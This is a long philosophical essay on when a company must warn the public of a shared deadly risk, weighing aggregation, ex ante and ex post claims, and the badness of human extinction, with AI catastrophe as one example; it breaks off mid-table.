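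In his review of *The Rules of Rescue*, Muñoz suggests basing all permissions on rights instead of costs. You may keep your kidney because it is yours, and you may not steal someone else's, even if you will die without it, because it is theirs. This fits companies better, because they own their money whether or not they can suffer. But the permission extends only as far as the owner's rights do. If people have a right not to be exposed to a deadly risk without being told, the company can't refuse to warn them merely because it owns the money.

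Perhaps a company's permission to refuse to pay for a warning comes only from its shareholders. Parfit denied that David's permission to save himself passes to a stranger, and managers who refuse to pay for a warning are likewise protecting other people's money. But shareholders appoint managers to act for them, whereas David never appointed the owner of the drug. A lawyer who looks after a client's savings may decline to give them away if the client could have declined. Similarly, managers may be able to act on their shareholders' permission, though they can't claim a stronger one than the shareholders have.

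This suggests that we should ask what each shareholder could justifiably refuse to do with her own $1,000. At B, her share of the bill averts 80 of the 80 million expected deaths. At A, it averts a hundred-millionth of one. It would plainly be wrong for her to refuse to spend $1,000 to save 80 lives, but nobody would blame her for refusing to spend it on a hundred-millionth of a life. This approach gives the verdicts most people want, but it still involves adding up harms, because each of the 80 lives belongs to a different person.

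### Does it matter who created the danger?

The rules so far treat the company as a rescuer, but A and B created the risks that they can now remove. People generally think we must give up more to avoid killing someone than to save someone from a danger we had nothing to do with. Philosophers disagree about how our own losses affect duties such as the duty not to kill, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three positions.

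On the simplest view, our losses count against these duties in the usual way but are less likely to outweigh them, because the duties are stronger. If the duty not to expose people to deadly risks were ten times as strong as the duty to rescue them, this would cancel out the tenfold weight that the company could give its own losses. The company would then have to pay up to $130,000 for each person at risk, and the $1 billion warning would become obligatory at about 7,700 people, the same number as for the regulator. A could still keep quiet. The company would have to pay more for each person because it created the danger, but the total would still rise with the number of people.

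Other philosophers think that an agent's own losses never count against the duty not to kill. On their view, you may not kill an innocent person to keep your legs, or even to save your life. If this applied to the two companies, A would have to spend $1 billion to warn one man, just as B would to warn 8 billion people. That seems too strict as a general rule about risk, since every driver puts strangers in some danger for her own convenience. But a careful driver imposes far less than a 1% chance of killing somebody, and a company can usually avoid the cost of a warning by not selling the product. The hard case is a company that learns of the danger when only a warning can help.

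The remaining position is that our losses count against some of these duties but not others. On one version, they may count when someone's death would be a side effect of what we do, but not when we need the death to achieve our aim. Pummer thinks you might be allowed to save your life by pushing away a boulder that would then roll onto a stranger's hand. Neither company needs anyone to die, so on this view their losses might count. But they would be trading other people's lives for money, which is much worse than trading a stranger's hand for your own life. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has asked defenders of views like this to explain why a loss should count against one duty and not another.

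The company's profits matter too. Suppose A has made $3 billion from the product that endangers the man. After paying $1 billion to warn him, it would still be $2 billion better off than if it had never made the product. It would be strange for A to call that payment a sacrifice, when it made the money by putting him in danger. This reasoning doesn't depend on how many people are at risk, so A may have to give up its profits from the danger even for one person. The number of people would affect how much A must pay only once those profits had run out.

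Two companies may also create a danger together. If B and a rival each owed half of the $1 billion and the rival refused to pay, B might say that it had to pay only its own $500 million, even if that bought no warning. The philosopher Liam Murphy holds that our duty to promote the good never requires more of us than it would if everyone else did their part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that, under this view, if two people could save a life for $10 each and one refused, the other would have no duty to spend $20. That is hard to believe of a passer-by, and even harder to believe of a company that helped create the danger.

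## Does a danger shared by everyone create strong claims or weak ones?

If Company B keeps quiet about the danger it has created, there is a 99% chance that no one will die. Anyone who complains about its silence is therefore complaining about a death that probably won't occur, and it isn't obvious how strong that complaint is.

Philosophers measure claims under risk in two ways. An *ex ante* claim belongs to a particular person and depends on her own chance of harm before anyone knows who the victims will be. An *ex post* claim belongs to whoever turns out to suffer the harm, and depends on how bad the harm is for that person, discounted by the chance that anyone suffers it.

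In an example from an online *Summary* of an earlier version of Emma Curran's paper on aggregation, Bernard will die of a disease unless he gets five doses of a medicine. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and one dose each would protect all five. Ex ante, Bernard has the strongest claim, because he faces near-certain death and each of the others faces a one-in-five risk. Ex post, one person dies whatever we do, and the one of the five who would otherwise die has as strong a claim as Bernard.

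In the comments below the summary, the philosopher Richard Chappell asks why a risk that never materialises should give anyone an ex post claim. One reply is that we have to decide before we know the outcome, so a theory that depended on the outcome could not guide us. The discount matters too, because without it we would be comparing a migraine with a death, and could not relieve someone's horrid migraine if doing so had a one-in-100-billion chance of killing a bystander.

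### Separate risks and shared ones

Suppose each of 8 billion people faces a one-in-a-million risk of death. The risks are *independent* if they strike people separately, as when everyone takes a pill that kills one person in a million at random. They are *correlated* if one event would kill everyone or no one, as a huge asteroid might. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both cases.

With the pill, the chance that everybody survives is 0.999999 to the power of 8 billion, which has more than 3,400 zeros after the decimal point. The number of deaths will almost certainly be between 7,600 and 8,400. The asteroid has a 99.9999% chance of killing nobody and a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, so it cannot kill only 8,000.

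| | Independent risks (the pill) | Correlated risk (the asteroid) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | One in a million | One in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 99.9999% |
| Strongest ex ante claim | Against a one-in-a-million risk | Against a one-in-a-million risk |
| Strongest ex post claim | Against a virtually certain death | Against a one-in-a-million risk |

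The last row needs some explanation. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, suggests working out ex post claims by ranking people in each possible outcome as "the worst-off", "the second worst-off" and so on. He applies this to a case of Michael Otsuka's, in which a separate gun points at each of 40 million Californians, each with a one-in-40-million chance of firing. There is a 63% chance that at least one person dies, a 26% chance that at least two do and an 8% chance that at least three do. The worst-off Californian therefore has a claim against death at 63% of full strength, the second worst-off at 26%, and so on.

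With 8 billion people and the pill, thousands of places at the top of the ranking carry an almost undiscounted claim. With the asteroid, the worst-off person dies only if everyone does, so every place carries the same one-in-a-million claim. When everyone shares a danger equally, then, the two ways of measuring claims agree. (Sophia Reibetanz Moreau would count ex post claims only when harm is guaranteed. Steuwer objects that a coin toss that will harm one of two people could always land on its edge and harm neither, and so remote a possibility can't make much moral difference.)

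### Three vaccines and some glass boxes

Johann Frick defends ex ante claims in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, retells Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines:

| Vaccine | What it does |
|---|---|
| Safe | Saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs |
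| Chancy | Gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| Selective | Saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 whose names the doctors know |

Frick prefers the chancy vaccine. Suppose Ann were the only child at risk, and we rate a healthy life at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The safe vaccine would give her 8 and the chancy one an average of 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the chancy one. The same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell each child that they did what was best for that child on the evidence they had.

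The ex post view rejects the chancy vaccine, because about a thousand children will die and each death is far worse than a paralysed leg. It also has trouble explaining why the selective vaccine is worse than the chancy one, since a thousand children die in either case. Scanlon took the ex post view but later changed his mind, and Rüger notes that Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's article for the change.

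Rüger himself isn't persuaded. He imagines a villain who has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. The last box is made of ordinary glass, so if he shoots at it he will kill Zeta, the hostage inside. The other 25 are made of heavy glass that will divert the bullets, but the splinters will disfigure the hostages and lower the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists will spare Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the last one. Each hostage can expect a life worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the last box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view you should let him kill whoever is in the last box. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make such a difference, and it is hard to disagree.

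Steuwer proposes a version of the ex ante view that avoids this result. In one of Otsuka's cases, a dust cloud would kill exactly one Californian, who has a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who she is, but it is already settled that she would be the one to die, so Steuwer gives "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" a full-strength claim. In another case, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will pick the victim at random. No one is doomed before the wheel spins, so Steuwer thinks each Californian has only a tiny claim. The hostage in the last box resembles the Californian with the predisposition, so on Steuwer's view that hostage has a full-strength claim even though nobody knows who it is.

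Either everyone Company B endangers will live or everyone will die. There is no hidden victim of this kind, because no one can be described as worse placed than the rest.

### Ten patients or a safer country

Curran argues that a danger like this gives people weak claims on either measure. In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can afford one of two projects. He could pay for a treatment that is almost certain to save ten patients who will otherwise die. Or he could pay for AI security research in a country of 100 million people, who each face a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of dying in a single AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment.

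If Arthur compares ex ante claims one at a time, he must treat the patients. Treatment would almost certainly save each of them, while the research would reduce each citizen's risk by only one in two million.

Partial aggregation might still favour the research if the citizens' claims were relevant and Arthur could add them up. To find out whether they are, Curran turns Voorhoeve's account of relevance into a *sacrifice test*, on which a lesser harm is relevant only if a person may avoid it by letting someone else suffer the greater harm. She applies the test to Harry, who sees a child choking on a sweet across the road when nobody else is there to help. The road is fairly dangerous and he can't see far along it, so crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him. Most people would say that he must cross. A tiny risk of death therefore fails the test when someone else is likely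 to die, and Arthur may not add up the 100 million tiny risks.

Curran knows that people may judge differently if Harry has to enter an abstract lottery instead of crossing a road, but she trusts everyday cases more.

Ex post claims do not help the citizens, because their risks are correlated. If the risks were independent, about 50 more citizens really would die without the research, and Arthur could justify himself to the ten patients by pointing to those deaths. As it is, there is a 99.99995% chance that the research will make no difference to whether anyone dies, so Arthur could not justify himself to the patients if he let them die for it. The citizens have 100 million ex post claims against death, but Arthur must discount each one almost to nothing. Nobody may let another person die to avoid an extra one-in-two-million risk of her own death, so these claims fail the sacrifice test too.

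Curran thinks expected deaths are a useful measure when they track what we can reasonably expect to happen, which they don't do here. She doesn't think they matter in themselves.

One way to resist her conclusion is to decide which claims are relevant before discounting any. The citizens would then have claims against death, which are clearly relevant to the patients' claims, and Arthur could add them up and then discount them. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over a remote island with a single inhabitant. The route would save a great many passengers time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on the islander. If the islander's claim counted as a claim against death when we judged relevance, the passengers' convenience could never count against it, and no airline could use the route, which would be absurdly cautious.

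Others have also found that scepticism about numbers makes remote catastrophes seem less urgent. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, starts from Taurek's view that numbers never count, and concludes that much then depends on how likely an intervention is to make a difference. Curran has reservations about her own result. She thinks a plausible theory must at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks and must forbid us to let a man die on a railway track to spare passengers a delay, but she suspects no theory can consistently do both.

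### A hundred Texans and eight million New Yorkers

Francis thinks a theory can do both. In his central case, a hundred Texans face certain death, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a single event will kill eight million New Yorkers, so the expected number of deaths in New York is 800. We can save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers, but not both. The usual ex ante and ex post versions of partial aggregation favour the Texans, for the reasons Curran gives, but Francis thinks we should protect the New Yorkers.

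Francis's objection to the ex ante view begins with a lottery that will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers at random to die. We can save those 800 people or a Californian called Ted, who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, so on the ex ante view we should save Ted and let 800 people die. Francis then makes the lottery larger. A trillion people, drawn at random from a population of a quintillion, will die unless we let Ted lose his left hand. Each person in that population has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and if that chance is irrelevant when weighed against the loss of a hand, then on the ex ante view we should save the hand.

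Cases like Ted's lead Frick to say that individual complaints are only one part of morality. Complaints give us what he calls reasons of equity, which favour Ted. But we also have reasons to make people better off, whoever they turn out to be, and these can outweigh Ted's complaint when 800 lives are at stake.

Francis finds this pluralism needlessly complicated. As Seth Lazar points out, if we simply add up our reasons to make people better off, enough headaches will again outweigh a death. Frick agrees that he must limit which benefits can be added up. But once he has found a limit that gives the right answer about Ted, headaches and every other case, Francis doesn't see why Frick would still need reasons of equity.

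This seems a little hasty. If the choice were between saving Ted and saving one randomly chosen New Yorker, many people would want to save Ted for reasons of equity, since only he has a strong complaint. Francis accepts that a theory could give known victims some limited priority, though he leaves this out of his own for simplicity. Pluralism also fits the duty to warn quite well, because it lets 8,000 expected deaths count heavily against a company's silence even if no individual has a strong complaint. But Frick still has to explain which benefits can be added together when people face risks, which is the question Curran and Francis are trying to answer.

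Francis's objection to the ex post view uses three more lotteries. In each of them, we can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million bystanders from breaking a finger:

| Who has to play | Each player's risk of death | Chance that someone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 99 million people with one ticket each | One in 100 million | 99% |
| Ted, with 99 million tickets | 99% | 99% |
| Bill, with one ticket | One in 100 million | One in 100 million |

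We should clearly rescue Ted from his 99% risk and let the bystanders break their fingers. The ex post view considers only the chance that someone will die, so it implies that we should also let the bystanders break their fingers when 99 million people play. But if Bill plays alone, we may surely prevent the broken fingers instead. After all, we drive people with broken fingers to hospital, although this puts pedestrians at a slight risk of death.

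Bill's own risk is the same whether he plays alone or with 99 million others, yet on the ex post view the bystanders' fingers matter in one case and not in the other. Francis thinks this conflicts with the main reason for distrusting aggregation, which was to take each person's claim separately. He holds that the strength and relevance of a claim can't depend on how many other people have claims like it. (This is weaker than Scanlon's individualist restriction, because we may still add up claims once we have found them relevant.) Otsuka replies that if somebody dies, the victim will be a real person, so we should recognise a strong claim even though we can't yet say whose it is. Francis argues that if we lined up all 99 million players, we would find none who faces a 99% risk of death, and there is nobody else to have the claim.

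Francis combines the two objections into an argument for protecting the New Yorkers:

1. We should save the 800 randomly chosen New Yorkers instead of Ted, so a one-in-10,000 risk of death must be relevant to a certain death.
2. Whether a New Yorker's claim is relevant can't depend on what happens to other people, so it remains relevant if a single event would kill all eight million.
3. We may therefore add up the New Yorkers' claims, and they outweigh the claims of the hundred Texans.

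### How can a claim be both weak and strong?

A small risk of death now seems to give someone a claim that is strong enough to count against a certain death but too weak to stop us from preventing broken fingers. Francis explains this by distinguishing three things that people might mean by the strength of a claim:

| Kind of strength | What it determines | How Francis measures it |
|---|---|---|
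| Aggregative | How much the claim adds to the total | The harm multiplied by its probability |
| Relevance-retaining | Whether the claim still counts against a stronger one | The worst harm the person might suffer |
| Irrelevance-making | Whether the claim can exclude weaker ones | The harm multiplied by its probability |

Francis calls this the "Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance" view. Each New Yorker might die, so her claim counts against a Texan's even though it adds only a ten-thousandth of a death to the total. Bill might die too, but his one-in-100-million risk is too small to exclude anybody's broken finger. The flight path in Curran's reply is also permissible on this view, because a tiny risk to the islander can't exclude the passengers' convenience. The view also implies that Arthur should fund the research, because he may weigh 50 expected deaths against ten.

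Joe Horton objects to views of this kind. Suppose that one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless we let everyone in Texas have a migraine. Each Californian faces only a tiny risk, so on Francis's view enough migraines would outweigh the death, and we should prevent them and let the Californian die. Horton thinks it bizarre to say this and also insist that no number of migraines could outweigh the death of someone we can identify.

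Francis answers that a person who is certain to die has a powerful complaint against being abandoned, and that no Californian does. He adds that we already seem to distinguish certain deaths from small risks spread over many people. By one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If pollution is proportional to spending, the manufacture of in-flight entertainment systems may cause between 100 and 330 of these deaths a year. Few people conclude that airlines must stop showing films. But if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people each year because of a rare allergy, the case for closing them would seem much stronger.

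Francis is less confident about how to describe the people at risk. Suppose that a virus is certain to kill Superman, and we know only that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. We could say that one person faces certain death or that two people each face a 50% risk, and the choice of description may decide whether we save him. When everyone has the same information, Francis's solution is to describe people in whatever way matches their own estimates of the risks they face. But a company that owes the public a warning usually knows more than the public does, so his solution doesn't cover it. This matters little for Company B, because if everyone will live or everyone will die, then Clark Kent, Bruce Wayne and "the worst-off person" all face the same risk.

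### Which of them is right?

Curran thinks that adding up small risks would be disrespectful to someone who is certain to die, and Francis disagrees, so an appeal to respect can't settle their dispute.

Harry's case supports Curran. Harry must run a tiny risk to save the child, so if the sacrifice test is sound, Francis is wrong to count tiny risks against certain deaths. But the test concerns what Harry may refuse to do for his own sake. Parfit showed in his reply to Taurek that this doesn't settle what somebody else should do when the risks fall on other people.

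Ted's case is a serious problem for the ex ante view but not for Curran's version of the ex post view, because 800 New Yorkers really will die if we save Ted. To answer Curran, Francis therefore needs the second step of his own argument, that the relevance of one person's claim can't depend on whether other people would die in the same event.

That step is plausible. Suppose a government could protect New York's eight million people either from separate one-in-10,000 risks of death or from a single event with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing them all. On Curran's ex post view, preventing the separate risks could justify leaving a hundred other people to die, but preventing the single event could not. Each New Yorker would be in the same danger either way, and she might well be puzzled that her claim counted for less because the whole city would die with her. Curran can reply that protecting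 people from the separate risks is sure to save lives, while protecting them from the single event will almost certainly save nobody. The difference is real, but it seems a poor reason to give the city less protection.

### When a warning costs only money

Curran and Francis both weigh a small risk against certain deaths. But a warning often costs only money, and then the claims of people who share a small risk look much stronger.

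If the risk from Company B were reduced to one in a million and its warning still cost $1 billion, the warning would avert 8,000 expected deaths at $125,000 each. That is still about a hundredth of the regulators' $13 million, so full aggregation would require B to warn.

Pairwise comparison may not require B to warn. If a million shareholders would each lose $1,000, each would lose far more than anyone else stands to gain, since removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth only $13 at the regulators' rate. If the same total loss were spread over a hundred million shareholders, each would lose only $10, and B might have to warn.

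Under partial aggregation, B must first decide whether a one-in-a-million risk of death is relevant to the loss of $1,000. That is about the risk of ten car trips in the United States, going by Francis's figure of roughly one fatal injury per ten million trips. A person would probably be entitled to refuse that risk if it would only save a stranger $1,000, though not if the stranger were choking. If so, the risk passes Curran's sacrifice test, and 8 billion such risks easily outweigh the shareholders' losses. Curran's argument against the AI research therefore doesn't excuse B's silence. The result is less clear if the warning would ruin a single owner, because a decent person might have to run a tiny risk to save a stranger from ruin.

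Arthur also differs from B in having no part in the danger. Curran's argument is only about beneficence, the duty to do good for others.

The dispute between Curran and Francis matters again if the warning itself would cause deaths. Suppose B's announcement were certain to cause a panic that killed ten people. At a risk of one in a million, Curran's reasoning implies that B should keep quiet to spare the ten. Francis would have B speak, because he would weigh 8,000 expected deaths against the ten certain ones.

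### A 10% risk

Some people who work on AI think the risk it poses is far greater than one in a million. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI with human intentions, wrote that people at the company sincerely believe AI might wipe out humanity. He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company. Fortune (2026) reports that a colleague, Samuel Marks, also spoke up in a personal capacity, saying that more senior employees were more concerned.

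Hubinger's figure is one researcher's estimate. Axios calls such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but also says it would be reckless to ignore them. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, Hubinger described the risk from existing models as low but worried about future systems that could improve themselves.

Suppose that the risk from Company B is 10%. The expected number of deaths rises to 800 million, though there is still a 90% chance that nobody will die. Each of the 8 billion people faces a 10% chance of death. No one has to bear that risk to save a shareholder $1,000 or to save a stranger's job. Even if we compare people one at a time, without adding up their claims, a single person's claim is enough to require the warning when it costs each shareholder $1,000.

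For the same reason, Company A would have to warn the one man it endangers if his risk were 10% and its shareholders stood to lose the same amounts. His claim would then be exactly as strong as that of each of the 8 billion people. Raising the risk from one in a million to 10% makes each claim 100,000 times stronger, however many people face the risk.

A 10% risk of death also passes the sacrifice test against a certain death. If one in ten people who crossed the road were killed, Harry would not have to cross it, even to save a choking child. Partial aggregation therefore allows the combined claims of 8 billion people to outweigh those of the ten who would die in a panic, so B must warn. Only strict pairwise comparison still requires B to keep quiet, because a certain death is worse than a 10% risk of death.

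Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* reaches a similar view of AI, even though it argues that contractualists should generally prefer charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) to work on preventing human extinction. In one example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. We can remove either Amy's risk or theirs. On average, two of the 200 would die if we didn't help them, but contractualists who measure claims ex ante should probably help Amy, because her claim is 50 times stronger than anyone else's. Rethink Priorities concedes that contractualists, too, should clearly favor reducing the risk from AI over fighting global poverty if the risk to people now alive is high enough and we can reduce it by enough.

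### How much would a warning help?

The second half of that concession matters as much as the first. Curran insists that the strength of a claim depends on how far an act reduces the risk, not on how great the risk was to begin with. Companies A and B could remove the danger entirely by issuing a warning, but a real company might only reduce it slightly. If the risk is 10% and the warning costs $1 billion, the possibilities look like this:

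| Risk after the warning | Reduction for each person | Expected deaths averted | Cost per expected death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 800 million | $1.25 |
| 9% | 1% | 80 million | $12.50 |
| 9.99% | One in 10,000 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 9.9999% | One in a million | 8,000 | $125,000 |

In the last row, everyone is in great danger, but each person's claim to a warning is no stronger than if she faced a one-in-a-million risk that the warning would remove. Rethink Priorities notes that people commonly assume efforts to prevent extinction could reduce the risk by about one in 10,000, the reduction shown in the third row.

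A public warning about AI might well belong near the bottom of the table. People who hear about toxic dust can protect themselves by staying indoors, but they have no comparable way to protect themselves from human extinction. The warning would have to work indirectly, for instance by persuading governments to restrict the technology or companies to slow down. Since Hubinger and others have already told the public that AI could kill everyone, another warning may add little unless it includes new information, such as test results that only the company has seen.

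Curran notes that her argument doesn't apply to the few acts that affect the future with near certainty, such as leaving money in a trust. She also notes that if people are already in great danger, we may have reason to give extra weight to improving their prospects even slightly, as we do for people who are badly off in other ways. This could make a claim in the last row somewhat stronger than one against an isolated one-in-a-million risk, though she doesn't estimate by how much.

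Contractualists can add a third, because they assess principles rather than single acts. Suppose a thousand warnings from different companies would each reduce the 10% risk by one in 10,000, and together would remove it. If a principle let each company keep quiet because its own warning would achieve so little, every person would still face the whole 10% risk, and any one of them could object to the principle on her own behalf. The companies could object to the combined cost of $1 trillion, but that is only $125 for each person at risk.

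## Is the death of everyone worse than the deaths of each?

Every claim considered so far belongs to someone whom Company A or Company B might kill. But B's event would also prevent anyone else from ever being born, and would end everything people had handed down, from languages to mathematics. A's silence can't have that result. If this further loss matters, B may have a different kind of reason to warn, which A lacks, and not just a stronger version of the reason they share.

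The further loss when everyone dies is harder to identify than it seems. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too young, even if humanity never goes extinct. The difference seems to be that, without extinction, other people will outlive them.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes:

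1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive;
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. He expected most people to think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much bigger.

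Parfit would be wrong if only deaths mattered. With 8 billion people alive, the lesser war would kill 7.92 billion, and the greater war would kill only 80 million more. But he was thinking about what the survivors could still do. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If civilisation's whole possible history were a single day, less than a second would have passed.

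Parfit thought that two very different groups could agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn all the happiness that future people would have enjoyed. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements of these kinds may still be to come.

On the utilitarian version, the loss of future lives far outweighs the deaths of people alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates, conservatively by his own account, that 10 million billion people could still live. A 1% risk of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 100 trillion future lives, on top of the 80 million expected deaths. Counting those lives lowers the cost of B's warning from $12.50 per death averted to a thousandth of a cent per life. This calculation is fully aggregative, and almost all the people it counts don't exist yet.

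### Do other people agree with Parfit?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put Parfit's question to 1,251 people in Britain and then to 855 in the United States. They replaced his 99% with 80%, to make it more believable that humanity would recover. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which gap was bigger. Different groups read different versions:

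| Version | British participants who thought the gap before extinction was bigger | American participants who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

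All the differences from the basic version were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the American sample. Oxford students gave similar answers, with 37% agreeing with Parfit in the basic version and 77% in the utopian one. Among people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, 86% agreed with him without prompting.

The researchers conclude that people concentrate on the victims and overlook the future. The zebra result supports this, since people presumably grieve less over zebras. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still weren't persuaded after an explicit reminder that extinction would leave humanity with no future. Some of them may have thought about the people who would never be born and not regarded their absence as a loss. When the same team earlier asked 183 Americans whether a new happy person makes the world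 better, the average answer was close to neutral.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked participants why extinction would be bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Yet 251 Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction only sixth of eight public priorities, just behind law and order.

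Thinking about numbers didn't much change how people prioritized preventing extinction. In one experiment, half of the participants first said how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. This lowered the median probability at which they would make preventing extinction the highest priority from 20% to 9.5%. But when they then had to divide resources between preventing extinction and matters like health care, they gave extinction no more weight than the other half did.

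### People who would never exist

Suppose that B's event happens and, as a result, a girl called Rosa, who would have been born in 2090, never exists. She can't suffer the loss of her life, so she can't have a claim against it. According to Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick agree with Scanlon that nobody can have an interest in being brought into existence. For all three, then, the wrongness of extinction can't come from the many people it would prevent from existing.

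If Rosa had a claim to exist, every child a couple decides not to have would presumably have one too. Most of these claims would be impossible to meet, because a woman who conceives one child in May can't conceive a different one in June.

Beard and Kaczmarek think that Finneron-Burns and Frick dismiss Rosa's claim to exist too quickly, and that nothing in Finneron-Burns and Frick's moral theories rules out such a claim. They draw on Parfit, who argued that causing someone to exist can benefit her, even if it wouldn't have been worse for her never to exist. It seems natural for a happy woman to be grateful that she was born. But it is harder to turn her gratitude into a complaint, because Rosa has nothing to complain about if she is born, and there is nobody to complain if she isn't.

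Rosa is in a different position from a boy who will be born next year and might die in B's event when he is ten. He will exist, he can be harmed, and he has as good a claim as anyone alive today. B can't warn him yet, but it can protect him by warning his parents.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran grants that people in the far future have complaints like ours. She sets aside the *non-identity problem*, which is that acts affecting the distant future also change who is born, so the people who result usually can't say they would otherwise have been better off. Even so, she finds their claims very weak, because nothing we do now is likely to make much difference to any one of them.

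Curran worries that her reasoning might also rule out government preparation for ordinary disasters. In one of her cases, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city's 10 million inhabitants, and the money that would protect them could instead cure a dying man called Donald. Contractualism seems to require curing Donald, even though the expected death toll in the city is 5,000. She replies that a government can defend a whole programme of such projects, since the programme is very likely to save somebody eventually. She also points out that evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings reliably work when disaster strikes, whereas we have little idea how to steer the far future.

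Like the evacuation plan, B's warning has a low chance of saving anyone because the event is unlikely, not because the warning might fail. But a danger that arises once doesn't become more likely as the years pass, so B would still have to defend its warning as part of a wider practice of warning people about such dangers.

Curran also assumes that the number of future people is fixed. That is reasonable when the question is how well they will live, but extinction would reduce the number to zero. Her concession therefore helps people who will exist anyway, but not Rosa.

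### Are the stakes high enough to override everything else?

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who think that we should usually do whatever is best for the very long-term future, argue that ordinary moral permissions and restrictions lose their force when enough is at stake. *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen 2022) discusses this as the Stakes Principle. The principle would make B's duty literally overwhelming, since no loss to the company could outweigh 100 trillion lives.

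The principle looks plausible in cases like lying to a murderer to save ten people, where each of the ten stands to lose far more than the murderer does. Heikkinen tests it on an odder case, in which we could prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe, but only by leaving one person to die. The stakes could be as high as we like, because there could be any number of nails. Anyone who wouldn't let a person die to prevent broken nails must deny that high stakes are enough.

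Heikkinen makes a similar point with a woman called Lisa, who has $1 million to spend on medical treatment. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and help at least a million people. Under both partial aggregation and strict pairwise comparison, she should save the life. He suggests that humanity's survival may be like Lisa's foundation, because it reliably produces moderate benefits for a great many people. If so, people who distrust adding up small benefits can't appeal to the size of the future to show that B's duty is overwhelming. But this doesn't weaken the claims of people now alive, who stand to lose their lives.

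Heikkinen mentions a way to defend the future without any such sum. We might have a duty to preserve what humanity has achieved.

### Preserving humanity

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to such a thing is to try to sustain it.

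The two reasons call for different behaviour. Someone who values tigers as a species wants tigers to survive, but needn't want as many tigers as possible. Similarly, someone who values humanity can want people to exist in a thousand years without thinking that every couple should have ten children.

This supports Parfit's verdict on the two wars without adding anything up. A war that killed 99% of people would leave humanity terribly damaged but alive, while a war that killed everyone would destroy it. The argument also doesn't depend on any claim by Rosa, because what would be lost is humanity, which already exists.

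But humanity can't simply be everyone now living, because they will all be dead in little more than a century whatever B does. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns observes that people seem to think of humanity almost as a corporate entity, independent of its members, and that Frick leaves open what its survival would consist in.

*Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues that views like Frick's, which count some further value alongside the welfare of future people, inevitably face conflicts between the two. If humanity could survive only in misery, for example, its final value would be a reason to keep it going, while the welfare of its members would be a reason not to. Frick could say that welfare matters more when life is bad enough, but he would need to explain how to weigh the two.

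### What would the people now alive lose?

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts views about extinction into three groups. Parfit and Frick hold *further-loss views*, on which extinction is bad partly because of what it would prevent. On *equivalence views*, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. *Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better if there were no more people, though even they could object to being killed.

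Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, reaches an equivalence view by way of contractualism. She considers four possible objections to extinction:

| Objection | Can a contractualist use it? |
|---|---|
| It would prevent millions of people from being born | No |
| It would end rational life and civilisation | No |
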